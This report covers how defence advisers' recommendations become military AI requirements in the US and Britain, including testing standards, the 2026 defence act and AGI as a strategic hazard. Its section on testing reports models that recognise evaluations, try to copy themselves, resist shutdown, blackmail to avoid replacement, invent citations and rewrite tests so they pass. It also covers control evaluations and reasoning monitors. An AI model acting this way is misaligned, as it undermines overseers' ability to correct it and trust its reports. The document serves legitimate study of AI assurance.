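# Defence advisers and the safety of advanced AI: what they require, and how national security framing affects civilian safety

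## Who advises on military AI and how advice becomes a requirement

Governments that want artificial intelligence for their armed forces take advice from analysts at research centres, scientists on advisory boards, members of commissions, consultants and retired officers, all of them outside the chain of command. These defence advisers have written about weapons software for decades. Large language models, which companies build mainly for civilian customers and armed forces then adapt, have led them to also consider general-purpose systems and the possibility of machines that match people at most intellectual work. Advisers disagree about how soon such machines might exist and about what a military should demand of an AI system before trusting it.

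Advice of this kind becomes binding only when someone with authority writes it into a law, an order, a standard, a contract or a test, and somebody can usually grant an exception to each of these. Most of the public record of this process is American and concerns the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. A smaller part comes from Britain.

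### Who pays and who appoints

Federally funded research and development centres are the advisers closest to the Pentagon. Private non-profit organisations run them under long-term government sponsorship and stay out of ordinary commercial competition in exchange for access to officials and secret data. RAND runs several, including the National Defense Research Institute. The Pentagon gave that institute a $452 million task order for studies, modelling and war games, with options that could raise the total to $986 million, according to the official notice in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. MITRE runs other centres and specialises in systems engineering. The Institute for Defense Analyses studies weapons programmes and their test results, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University works on software and its security.

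Staff move between these centres and the department they advise. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, held several senior Pentagon posts and helped set up its Chief Digital and AI Office before taking charge of the RAND division that studies emerging risks, according to an interview RAND published. He and the engineer Joel Predd wrote a paper on the security problems that human-level AI would create.

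Advisory boards draw on outsiders who keep their other jobs. The Secretary of Defense appoints the members, and a federal law on advisory committees governs their meetings. Until this year, two boards dealt with AI: the Defense Science Board, which took on technical questions, and the Defense Innovation Board, which advised on adopting commercial technology and business practice. On January 29, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth approved their merger into a single Science, Technology and Innovation Board, which the War Department (2026) described as ending an era of "indecisive overlapping groups". The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) announced that the new board would hold three days of closed sessions in May on whether a missile-test site at Kwajalein Atoll should become a major test range.

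JASON, a group of about 70 scholars who choose their own new members, may be independent in what it writes, but it has depended on Congress to keep meeting. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) reported the end of the Pentagon's contract with the group, which dates from the 1950s. Congress then directed the department to keep consulting it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides*, the department asked for no money to do so, and the House added $3 million for overheads. MITRE has managed the group since, under a contract that ran to August 27, 2026. In May the Pentagon sought a successor and, citing "the need for unbiased research", planned to limit the field to federally funded and university-affiliated centres, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*.

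Congress also creates commissions, and its leaders appoint most of the members. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which delivered its final report in March 2021 and closed that October. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress founded in 2000, is permanent and reports every year.

Consultancies advise under contract, and many also build the systems they advise on. Booz Allen Hamilton and Deloitte are among the firms sharing a Pentagon data and analysis contract worth up to $510 million, according to the procurement news service G2Xchange. Gladstone AI, a far smaller company, wrote a 2024 report on catastrophic AI risk for the State Department. The British firm Faculty has developed AI for military customers and worked for the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.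 Accenture agreed to buy Faculty in January 2026.

Unlike all of these, former officers and officials who advise AI companies are paid or appointed by the supplier. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Anthropic set up an advisory council of former officials and legislators in 2025. Such advisers bring the companies knowledge of what the military needs, but they could clearly have conflicts of interest.

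### The terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, but Congress has put the term into law without defining it. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets American defence policy, orders the Pentagon to form an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's public database of AI law as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". In DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, the reporter Jon Harper borrowed a definition from IBM, under which a system must equal people "across any task". Officials who adopted this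 much stricter definition could put off dealing with AGI for years longer than officials who did not.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Mitre contrasts "narrow" AI, which solves one specific problem, with generative AI, for which people keep finding new uses. Testers know roughly which situations to try with a mine-detection program, but they cannot list every situation in which a headquarters might use a language model.

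Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. A capable system can be poorly aligned. For example, a coding agent told to make a failing test pass might rewrite the test instead of fixing the code. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a system. Congress addressed a related question when it told the steering committee to assess whether humans will be able to override AI through technical, policy or operational controls.

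Engineers use two older terms, specification and assurance. A specification states precisely what a system must and must not do. The specification for a program that identifies vehicles in aerial video might require that it never propose an ambulance as a target, and that it return no answer when the picture falls below a stated quality. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that the system will behave as required in a stated setting. The evidence may come from trials, records of use, inspection of the design or, in favourable cases, formal verification, which is machine-checked mathematical proof that a system's code or model satisfies its specification.

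Most of that evidence comes from what the Pentagon calls test, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV. Testing produces data, and evaluation interprets them. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether a system that does so serves its users' purpose. A program may satisfy every written requirement and still be useless to a gunner if the requirements omit that he has only four seconds to read the screen. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), in a letter to Hegseth about autonomous weapons, described the procedures as a way to ensure that such weapons function as intended, stay within geographic limits and allow for termination.

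### Safety and security

Safety is about preventing harm from a system's own failure, and security is about preventing harm from an adversary. In civilian life, different people often handle the two, but defence advisers tend to treat them together.

Suppose a program marks possible missile launchers in drone video. It might mark a snow-covered farm lorry because its training images included few vehicles under snow, which is a safety failure. An enemy might also cause an error by parking a decoy shaped like a launcher beside a school, or by slipping mislabelled pictures into the training data, a technique called data poisoning. These are security failures. All three errors look the same to the operator and may have the same consequences. The underlying weakness is often the same too, since a model that makes mistakes on unusual images gives an enemy a reason to create them.

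In the 2012 version of its directive on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon set out to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". Its list of causes, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy*, includes human error, malfunctions and coding errors alongside enemy cyber attacks.

Testers still need different methods to find accidental failures and failures caused by attacks. Trials in representative conditions can yield an error rate, which is a reasonable guide to accidents but a poor guide to attacks, because an adversary will look for the worst case. Militaries therefore also employ red teams, people who attack a system on its owner's behalf. In the 2026 act, Congress barred the secretary from eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing unless he first gives Congress a certification. It also ordered a security policy for all military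 AI covering data poisoning, counterfeit parts, unauthorised access and jailbreaks (prompts that lead a model to ignore its restrictions), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

Safety and security also conflict over disclosure. An engineer who publishes a flaw helps other users avoid an accident but also helps an enemy exploit it. Security concerns therefore make it harder to decide how much of a test result to make public.

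### Five routes from advice to requirement

The defence authorization act is the most valuable place for an adviser's recommendation, because it is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year and no defence secretary can repeal it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. Congress enforces the act through money, hearings and compulsory reports. For example, it limited funds for one command-and-control programme until the secretary supplies a framework for measuring progress. Only an official named in the act can waive a provision. The act bans the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and several other foreign sources, for instance, but the secretary may make case-by-case exceptions for research, training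 and evaluation, and for work such as counterterrorism.

Congress seldom sets technical standards itself. In section 1533 it told the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028, but it set no performance thresholds. A system counts as "major" if it has at least 500 users a year in the department and does not serve only research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems might have few users and so escape the mandatory assessment. They also doubt that the timetable suits a field in which companies release new frontier models many times a year. The coverage problem seems more serious, because Congress can shorten a deadline more easily than it can discover a system that nobody had to report.

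A directive is a standing order within the department. It binds officers and officials, who answer for it through the chain of command, but affects companies only through what the department then agrees to buy. Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, normally requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve a covered system before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive that review for an "urgent military need". Since the 2026 act, the department has had to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, but the notification requirement does not let Congress block a waiver.

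A new administration can withdraw its predecessor's orders on military AI. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued on June 5, 2026, Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2024 AI memorandum and told Hegseth to update the weapons directive within 90 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Gallego wrote his letter in response to that order, fearing that a hurried revision would shorten testing. Both chambers' drafts of the 2027 defence act also address autonomous weapons, and the Senate's would put a detailed policy into law, so that a later secretary could not simply rewrite it.

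The Defense Innovation Board's ethics principles for AI show that advice can be written into law yet left out of the Pentagon's strategy. The Pentagon adopted the principles in 2020. In December 2025, Congress required the new assessment framework to cover compliance with the department's ethical AI principles. Defense One (2026) found no mention of them in the AI strategy that the department released in January 2026.

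A technical standard describes an agreed method, such as the security guides of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. It binds suppliers once an authority makes it compulsory, and that authority can later relax it. Section 1513 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI, drawing on NIST's documents among others, and then to change its procurement rules, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow the framework. The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefit against the effect of "slowing down" AI development, which allows officials to choose weaker requirements.

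The officials who authorise software to run on military networks do much of the enforcing inside the department. An instruction from the Pentagon's chief information officer, in force since September 8, 2026, requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified input. They must give it the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code, and a human must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

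Contract clauses apply directly to companies, and the buyer can use them to demand safeguards or to forbid a supplier's own. The September instruction, for example, requires AI coding services to guarantee by contract that they will not train outside models on government data. In the January strategy, officials told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which leaves a company little room to prohibit a use that the law permits. Trump's June memorandum added that vendors must not be able to disable or degrade mission-critical systems without federal approval.

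The contracting agency enforces such terms, and its strongest remedy is to end the contract. The memorandum directs agencies to do this when a company shows a "repeated pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the policy. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), agencies can waive this requirement for at most a year and must report each waiver to the president's science and national security advisers. The main way a supplier can protect itself is to refuse the terms at the outset, as Anthropic did in a dispute with the Pentagon early in 2026.

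A **test protocol** sets which trials a system must pass, under what conditions and with what score, and every other route from advice to requirement eventually leads to someone who decides these things. An approval authority enforces the protocol by withholding permission to field the system, but can often let a system through on partial evidence. Hegseth widened that discretion for counter-drone systems, with or without AI, in a memorandum of September 28, 2026, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Where testing points to low or manageable risk, approvers are to issue interim or conditional permission while the paperwork continues. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and an official who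 rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memorandum leaves the tests in place but changes how much evidence an approver needs before granting permission, which may matter more to a soldier than the wording of the standard.

Britain has no annual act like the American one. Its Ministry of Defence sets most of its rules for military AI through internal policy, so ministers and officials there hold more of the power to impose or lift requirements.

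### Four positions

Advisers and their critics hold four broad positions. Some want evidence from testing before any deployment. Others regard AGI as a strategic hazard that could upset the balance between states or escape control. Advocates of speed think fielding AI later than China is the larger danger. Opponents of the security framing object to treating advanced AI chiefly in terms of threats and rivalry between states. Individuals often hold more than one of these views. Mitre, for example, wants military cyber operators to experiment with the newest models now, but also warns that a crash programme to build AGI might spur China to race.

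## The case for evidence before deployment

Engineers who test weapons and analyse their hazards believe that trust in a system should be based on evidence gathered in the conditions in which soldiers will use it. A fuse or a flight-control program has to pass trials and a hazard analysis before any unit receives it, and they think a trained model that could contribute to the same kinds of deaths should meet the same requirements.

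This argument does not depend on any belief about AGI. An early version came from scientists who thought AGI hardly deserved the Pentagon's attention.

### JASON's warning in 2017

The assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering sponsored JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), and academics gave most of the briefings behind it. The group was dismissive of recent warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, writing that claims of "existential threats" from AI seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It described AGI as a small research area with a visibility out of proportion to its success. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large data sets, was transforming the rest of AI, but the group expected it to affect AGI only modestly.

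The same scientists were much more worried about deep learning as engineering. They complained that it was weak on what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability, accountability and verifiability. They traced the weakness to how networks acquire their behaviour. Ordinary software engineering can keep the code that runs a network in order, but the network's behaviour depends mostly on millions or billions of numerical parameters that it acquires in training. Two networks that learn the same job from different data, or from the same data in a different order, end up with different parameters and will probably disagree in rare cases. Nobody can know how either would respond to every possible input.

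JASON illustrated the problem with a photograph of a panda, which a network had identified correctly with 57.7% confidence. Researchers added a faint pattern, calculated to shift the classification towards "gibbon". The picture still looked like a panda to a person, but the network now classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. JASON concluded that such errors will always exist when a network sorts images with millions of dimensions. It thought the military could probably not tolerate them, and that this could prevent military use, especially in lethal systems. It suggested making the network one component of a larger system, in which other parts supervise it and engineers can verify the whole by established methods.

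The dismissal of AGI looks worse now, because the systems that have since led Congress to legislate on AGI are deep networks. JASON had also quoted with approval a panel of AI researchers who thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research centre, reports that researchers have seen models attempt to copy themselves to outside systems and resist being shut down. These experiments do not establish that machines with lasting goals of their own now exist, but they make it harder to call worry about them uninformed.

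JASON's engineering complaint has held up much better. Networks now have up to trillions of parameters, and engineers still cannot tell how a network will behave by inspecting them. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying to raise a score, has added to the difficulty. JASON listed it among the promising alternatives to learning from labelled examples. According to CNAS, it has driven a growing share of progress in frontier models since late 2024, and it rewards whatever raises the score, including cheating.

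### How the system-safety standard works

Engineers take their method of hazard analysis from the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a 2012 standard that binds a supplier once a contract requires it. The analysis starts with a hazard and the mishap it could cause. A mishap is an event that unintentionally results in death, injury or damage, such as a gunner hitting a school bus after mistaking it for a missile launcher. Hitting a real launcher that the gunner aimed at is not a mishap, because the damage is intended.

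Engineers place each mishap in one of four severity classes:

- A catastrophic mishap could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million.
- A critical mishap could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital or cost at least $1 million.
- A marginal mishap could cause an injury that costs someone a day's work, or a loss of at least $100,000.
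- A negligible mishap falls below all of these.

For hardware, the engineer then estimates how likely the mishap is, on a scale from "frequent" to "improbable" (generally less than one in a million), and combines the two ratings into a level of risk. A catastrophic mishap is still a medium risk even when it is improbable. Only eliminating the hazard removes the risk, and training and warnings do not count as elimination.

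Software needs a different approach, because the drafters of the standard thought it "difficult at best" to determine how likely a single software function is to fail. Failure records from other software are little help, since most software serves one particular application. The drafters therefore replaced probability with the degree of control that the software has over dangerous equipment, and defined five categories:

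- Autonomous software controls the equipment with no possibility of a planned intervention to prevent a mishap.
- Semi-autonomous software also controls it, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene.
- "Redundant fault tolerant" software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions. Several independent safeguards must cover each hazard.
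- "Influential" software gives an operator less critical information, and the operator does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
- Software with no safety impact does none of these things.

Severity and control together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum safety work. Index 5 requires none once safety engineers have confirmed that rating. At index 4, engineers must run safety-specific tests. At index 3, the tests must be in-depth, and engineers must also analyse the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code.

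### A targeting tool that gains authority

Suppose an army has a tool that analyses drone video and recommends vehicles to strike. The hazard is that it mistakes a civilian lorry for a missile launcher and the people inside die. If the army changes only the tool's authority, the severity of that hazard remains catastrophic.

| How the army uses the tool | Control category | Criticality index | Minimum work |
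|---|---|---|---|
| The tool recommends a target, several independent checks can catch an error, and an officer decides | Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | In-depth safety testing; analysis of requirements, architecture and design |
| The tool starts the attack, but independent safety mechanisms have time to stop it | Semi-autonomous | 1 | All of the above, plus analysis of the code |
| The tool attacks with no possibility of intervention | Autonomous | 1 | The same as for semi-autonomous software |

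Information on which an officer decides to kill is safety-critical, so the advisory version does not fit the definition of "influential" software. Such software supplies "safety-related" information, a term used in the standard only for marginal and negligible harm. A programme office in a hurry might still call the advisory version "influential" because an officer makes the decision. That would lower the index to 3 and remove the analysis of the design.

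The advisory version also keeps its rating only while the independent checks are real. If the officer sees only the tool's own picture and has a few seconds to respond, an engineer could reasonably assign index 1 to the same software, because a human decision-maker with no other source of information does little to lower the rating.

At this severity, the table gives the same top rating to a tool that people can still stop and one that they cannot. If a tool's errors could cause critical injuries but no deaths, its index would move from 3 to 2 to 1 as the tool gained authority.

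The method allows a programme to go ahead without the evidence. If the programme skips the work for index 1, it must record the risk as "high", and its manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. For index 2, the recorded risk is "serious". In both cases, a representative of the users must agree before the responsible authority accepts the risk. The method therefore leaves a record of who decided to proceed.

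The standard also ranks ways to reduce risk. Changing the design to remove the hazard comes first, and procedures and training come last. Under the standard, programmes should avoid relying on these last two alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. Telling officers to double-check the tool's recommendations is a procedure of this kind.

The Pentagon has amended the standard but not replaced it. Change 1, of September 2023, added the protection of civilians to its objectives, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists that edition as current. *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a briefing by two Pentagon specialists, DeLuca and Vega, described a working group that was considering whether to revise the standard, cancel it or replace parts of it with civilian standards. The group's technical team had found 62 gaps. A new edition, MIL-STD-882F, would follow only if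 the group recommended one and a higher council approved it. Consultants also take part in this work. Lori Hales of Booz Allen Hamilton briefed an industry conference on it in *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (2023).

### Where a general-purpose model strains the method

The required analysis starts from a list of what the software must do. Engineers can write such a list for the targeting tool, but not a complete one for a language model in a headquarters. The control category also applies to a specific function, and a general-purpose model has no fixed set of functions. A model has no safety impact while a clerk uses it to draft leave forms, but it becomes a source of safety-critical information when an officer pastes in a list of vehicles and asks which to strike first. This change can happen without any engineer knowing about it.

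The standard requires analysis of the code for the most dangerous uses of software (index 1), but not for those at index 2, and this is the only task that differs between them. It is also the task that helps least with neural networks, because it reveals little about them. An engineer can still check the program that runs the model and its connections to other equipment, but most of what determines the model's answers lies in its parameters, for which JASON found hardly any established engineering practice.

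Independence is also hard to achieve. A programme might try to satisfy the "redundant fault tolerant" category by having a second copy of the model check the first, but both copies would make the same errors. CNAS recommends that agencies with sensitive uses consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can check another's. This should help, although developers who train on similar data may produce models that make similar errors.

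Evidence about a commercial model also goes out of date quickly. The standard requires the programme office to track changes throughout a system's life and to get formal acceptance again for any new or increased risk. That is manageable for a missile whose software changes once a year, but much harder for a frontier model. Good records would at least show which version the evidence concerns. The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction on AI-written code partly meets this need, since teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk.

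A practical answer is for engineers to narrow the model's job. They can restrict the inputs it receives, accept only a few kinds of output and put conventional software around it to block everything else. This follows JASON's advice to treat the network as a supervised component. It works, but it removes much of the flexibility that made the military want a general-purpose model.

### What the autonomous weapons directive adds

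MIL-STD-882E sets how much analysis the targeting tool needs. If the tool can select and attack targets without further human intervention, it is also an autonomous weapon, and Directive 3000.09 determines who must approve it.

The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, explains that a person must assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate without manual control. A commander could meet the requirement by sending the weapon into an area where he had good reason to expect only enemy vehicles, without confirming each strike.

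The engineering requirements are close to what test engineers would ask for anyway. Programmes must rigorously verify and validate hardware and software, then carry out developmental testing, while engineers are still building the system, and operational testing, with the people who will use it. DeLuca and Vega also list system safety, protection against tampering and cybersecurity among the design requirements. The testing must be realistic, with an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. A fair trial of the targeting tool would include decoys, smoke and vehicles under netting, and a team free to invent new tricks after watching the first day's results.

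The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both of the directive's senior reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the review before formal development begins, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the review before the weapon enters use. Any of these officials may ask for a waiver.

Trump's June order allowed 90 days for updating the directive, and that period ended on September 3. By early October the press had not reported a new version, so the existing text is probably still in force. The order also calls for a review every year. People disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and Noah Tan argued for updating the definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The definitions matter because a weapon that falls outside them does not have to go through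 the senior review.

### The duties and deadlines in the 2026 defence act

Three sections of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 put parts of the engineers' programme into law.

| Section | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Set up a team to develop methods for assessing AI models | June 1, 2026 |
| 1533 | Name lead organisations for particular areas of AI use | January 1, 2027 |
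| 1533 | Complete the assessment framework | June 1, 2027 |
| 1533 | Finish assessing major AI systems | January 1, 2028 |
| 1513 | Update Congress on the AI security framework | June 16, 2026 |
| 1061 | Notify Congress of a waiver under Directive 3000.09 | Within 30 days of each waiver |

Section 1533 comes closest to a general testing law for military AI. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation of a model's development and time periods for validating models. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of a model's "ultimate use", much as a model's rating under MIL-STD-882E depends on what people do with it. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step, and the team disbands at the end of 2030.

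The duty to assess covers only "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users, support military operations or the department's other functions, and be tied to an information system whose compromise would cause serious harm. The targeting tool would meet the last two conditions but would be exempt if only 60 analysts used it. A threshold based on severity would serve the engineers' purpose better than one based on the number of users.

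The security framework under section 1513 will cover contractors that develop or deploy AI for the department and those that only store or host it. Section 1061 extends the reporting duties on autonomous weapons. Congress had already required a briefing on any change to the directive and annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the new section does not require the Pentagon to report again when a waiver outlasts its expected duration. An "urgent" exception could therefore last for years without attracting further attention.

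Britain has set comparable requirements in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), a policy the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It puts into practice ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, including reliability. The main parts of the ministry must each appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. Because the policy applies to military AI in general, including office software as well as weapons, it avoids the American problem of small but dangerous systems falling below a threshold. But it is internal policy, so the ministry can withdraw it whenever it wants.

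British engineers also rely on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For a general-purpose model, this may be more useful than a fixed list of tasks, because the engineer has to state the assumptions and a reviewer can challenge them. Deciding which uses the argument should cover is still difficult.

### Testing models that may recognise a test

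Established testing methods treat a failure as a fault that will show up if engineers try enough realistic cases. In a CNAS working paper, Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu argue that misalignment is a separate problem. Making a system more capable usually makes it more reliable, but if the system has learned the wrong objective, greater capability may only help it pursue that objective more effectively.

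In one experiment, researchers trained a program to collect a coin in a series of obstacle courses. The coin always lay at the far right during training. When the researchers moved it, the program ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge. Every training run had looked like a success because reaching the coin and reaching the edge had required the same behaviour. Similarly, a targeting system might pass its trials by recognising the roads on which launchers usually travel instead of the launchers themselves.

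Frontier models are also difficult to test because they may recognise that they are being tested. In some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal features associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. These models date from 2025, and CNAS acknowledges that the worst behaviour has appeared in contrived experiments, such as one in which models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Milder deception has also occurred in realistic conditions. OpenAI found that GPT-5 sometimes invented citations or claimed to have done things it had not done, while its written reasoning contradicted what it told the user.

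Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, proposes in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) that ordinary military testing should cover scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its users did not give it. It recommends tests for sabotage, intentional lying, deliberate underperformance, and attempts by a model to gain unauthorised access or copy itself elsewhere. Testers would first run these tests during development, in controlled and unclassified settings, then repeat them during operational testing with realistic data. The programme would write acceptable failure rates into its test plan in advance and compare the results with those rates before deciding whether to deploy.

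Setting the rates in advance is sensible, because an office that has already spent its budget will be tempted to accept any result. But the rates mean little if the model behaves better in tests than in use. Evaluators would also have to work out how many trials they need to support a very low rate.

The more promising part of the proposal is therefore the control evaluation, which both organisations recommend. The testers assume that the model is working against its operators and test whether the safeguards would catch it. CNAS suggests giving a red team the same access as the model, such as the ability to send emails or change code, and asking the team to cause harm without being detected. The red team knows it is attacking the system, so it does not matter whether the model would have noticed the test. The results still depend on the team's skill, and a model may find a route that the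 team missed.

CNAS also wants test environments that closely imitate real military networks, much as cyber ranges do for computer attacks, and independent evaluators who do not rely on a developer's word. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can sometimes read a plan to deceive there. CNAS advises against contracts that reject every model whose reasoning contains such a plan, because developers may then train models to leave it out of the text, and monitors would lose a useful warning.

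Both organisations have a stake in the subject. Apollo sells expertise in the kind of testing it recommends, and CNAS acknowledges funding for its paper from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research. These interests are a reason to look closely at their evidence, much of which comes from developers' own published tests.

### The objection that testing takes too long

The Pentagon's leaders think its approval procedures are too slow. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Hegseth said on September 30, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The department's January AI strategy had already treated delay as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. The counter-drone task force was similarly critical of bureaucracy in the face of a fast-moving threat, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth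 issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (2026). Vincent's *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) says Hegseth reissued his counter-drone memorandum in November. According to ExecutiveGov, the memorandum also says lawyers should complete the legal review of a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

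The objection is clearly strong, because soldiers under drone attack may die while an office finishes the paperwork on a system that would have protected them. A hazard analysis of the new system will not include those deaths.

Engineers can reply that their method already matches the amount of work to the danger. Most office uses of AI would need little or no safety analysis under MIL-STD-882E, so the long reviews fall mainly on systems that can kill. A commander with an urgent need can also ask for a waiver or a formal acceptance of risk. Engineers also have no reason to defend duplicate tests, since reusing results saves time without discarding evidence. The memorandum requires approvers to use test results from other services and agencies, and section 1533 calls for procedures to reuse assessments from outside the Pentagon.

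They can also argue that distrust itself causes delays. Officers will hesitate to connect a powerful model to command systems or the open internet if they cannot predict what it will do. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three allied aircrew. CNAS cites such accidents as the reason for decades of investment in testing, and expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI. The Patriot accidents show the harm a failure can do, but they do not prove that more testing would have prevented them, because the Patriot was an established weapon that had already been tested.

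The engineers' method is easier to defend than their institutions, which have moved slowly. The Pentagon approved the charter of the group revising MIL-STD-882E in September 2021. Three years later, DeLuca and Vega reported, the group was still reviewing its list of gaps and had not yet sent its questions to the civilian standards bodies. In that time, suppliers had put several generations of language models on the market.

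Frontier models also make it harder to reuse evidence. If the Pentagon extended the memorandum's limit on repeat safety reviews to systems built on frontier models, someone would have to decide whether an updated model counts as a "material change". JASON's findings suggest that it should, because retraining can alter a network's answers in rare cases that the earlier trials never covered. But the approver would have a strong incentive to decide otherwise, with 30 days to answer before the matter reaches the secretary's office.

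## The case for treating AGI as a strategic hazard

Some defence strategists plan for AGI as they plan for nuclear or biological attack. They do not know how likely AGI is or when it might arrive, but they think the consequences would be so large that governments should prepare anyway. Because they worry about the balance of power between states and the safety of whole populations, their requirements differ from those of test engineers and include guarded data centres, controls on chips, limits on what companies may build, and understandings with rival states.

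RAND began an initiative on the subject in December 2023. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd accept that AGI is technically credible but do not predict when it will arrive. They think a government that dismissed the possibility would have no ideas ready if AGI arrived. Their argument holds even if AGI is fairly unlikely, but it is no basis for deciding how much a government should spend on preparing for it.

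### RAND's five problems

In February 2025, Mitre and Predd published a list of five national security problems that AGI poses, and Mitre presented it to a Senate subcommittee the following month. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers.

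The first problem is a decisive new weapon, or "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is a cyber capability so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that a country could use it to leave an enemy unable to strike back in kind. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) extend the idea to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They distinguish weapons that would let a state dominate others without disturbing nuclear deterrence from weapons that would destroy deterrence itself. Nuclear states deter attack because some of their weapons would survive a first strike, often on submarines that an enemy cannot find. AI that could locate those submarines would remove this protection. These examples are conjectures about what a very capable AI might discover.

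National power could also shift without any single breakthrough. Mitre points out that in military history, adopting a technology widely has mattered more than inventing it. AGI might change whether forces do better by hiding or searching, by using a few precise weapons or many cheap ones, and by centralising or delegating command. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) have since examined these contests for RAND, as well as the contest between cyber attack and defence. They suggest that the American military might have to change important parts of how it operates to exploit AI. A country could therefore build AGI first and still lose ground to a rival that reorganised its forces faster.

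The third problem is that AGI might help people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction, acting as what Mitre calls a "malicious mentor" that explains each step. He acknowledges that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building one, but expects AI agents that carry out tasks to narrow the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They also report that some AI systems without safeguards already outperform experts on virology benchmarks. These benchmarks are a better guide to a model's knowledge than to what a novice could do in a laboratory with its help. Aum is also an ambiguous example, because it had recruited trained scientists and still struggled to make an effective weapon.

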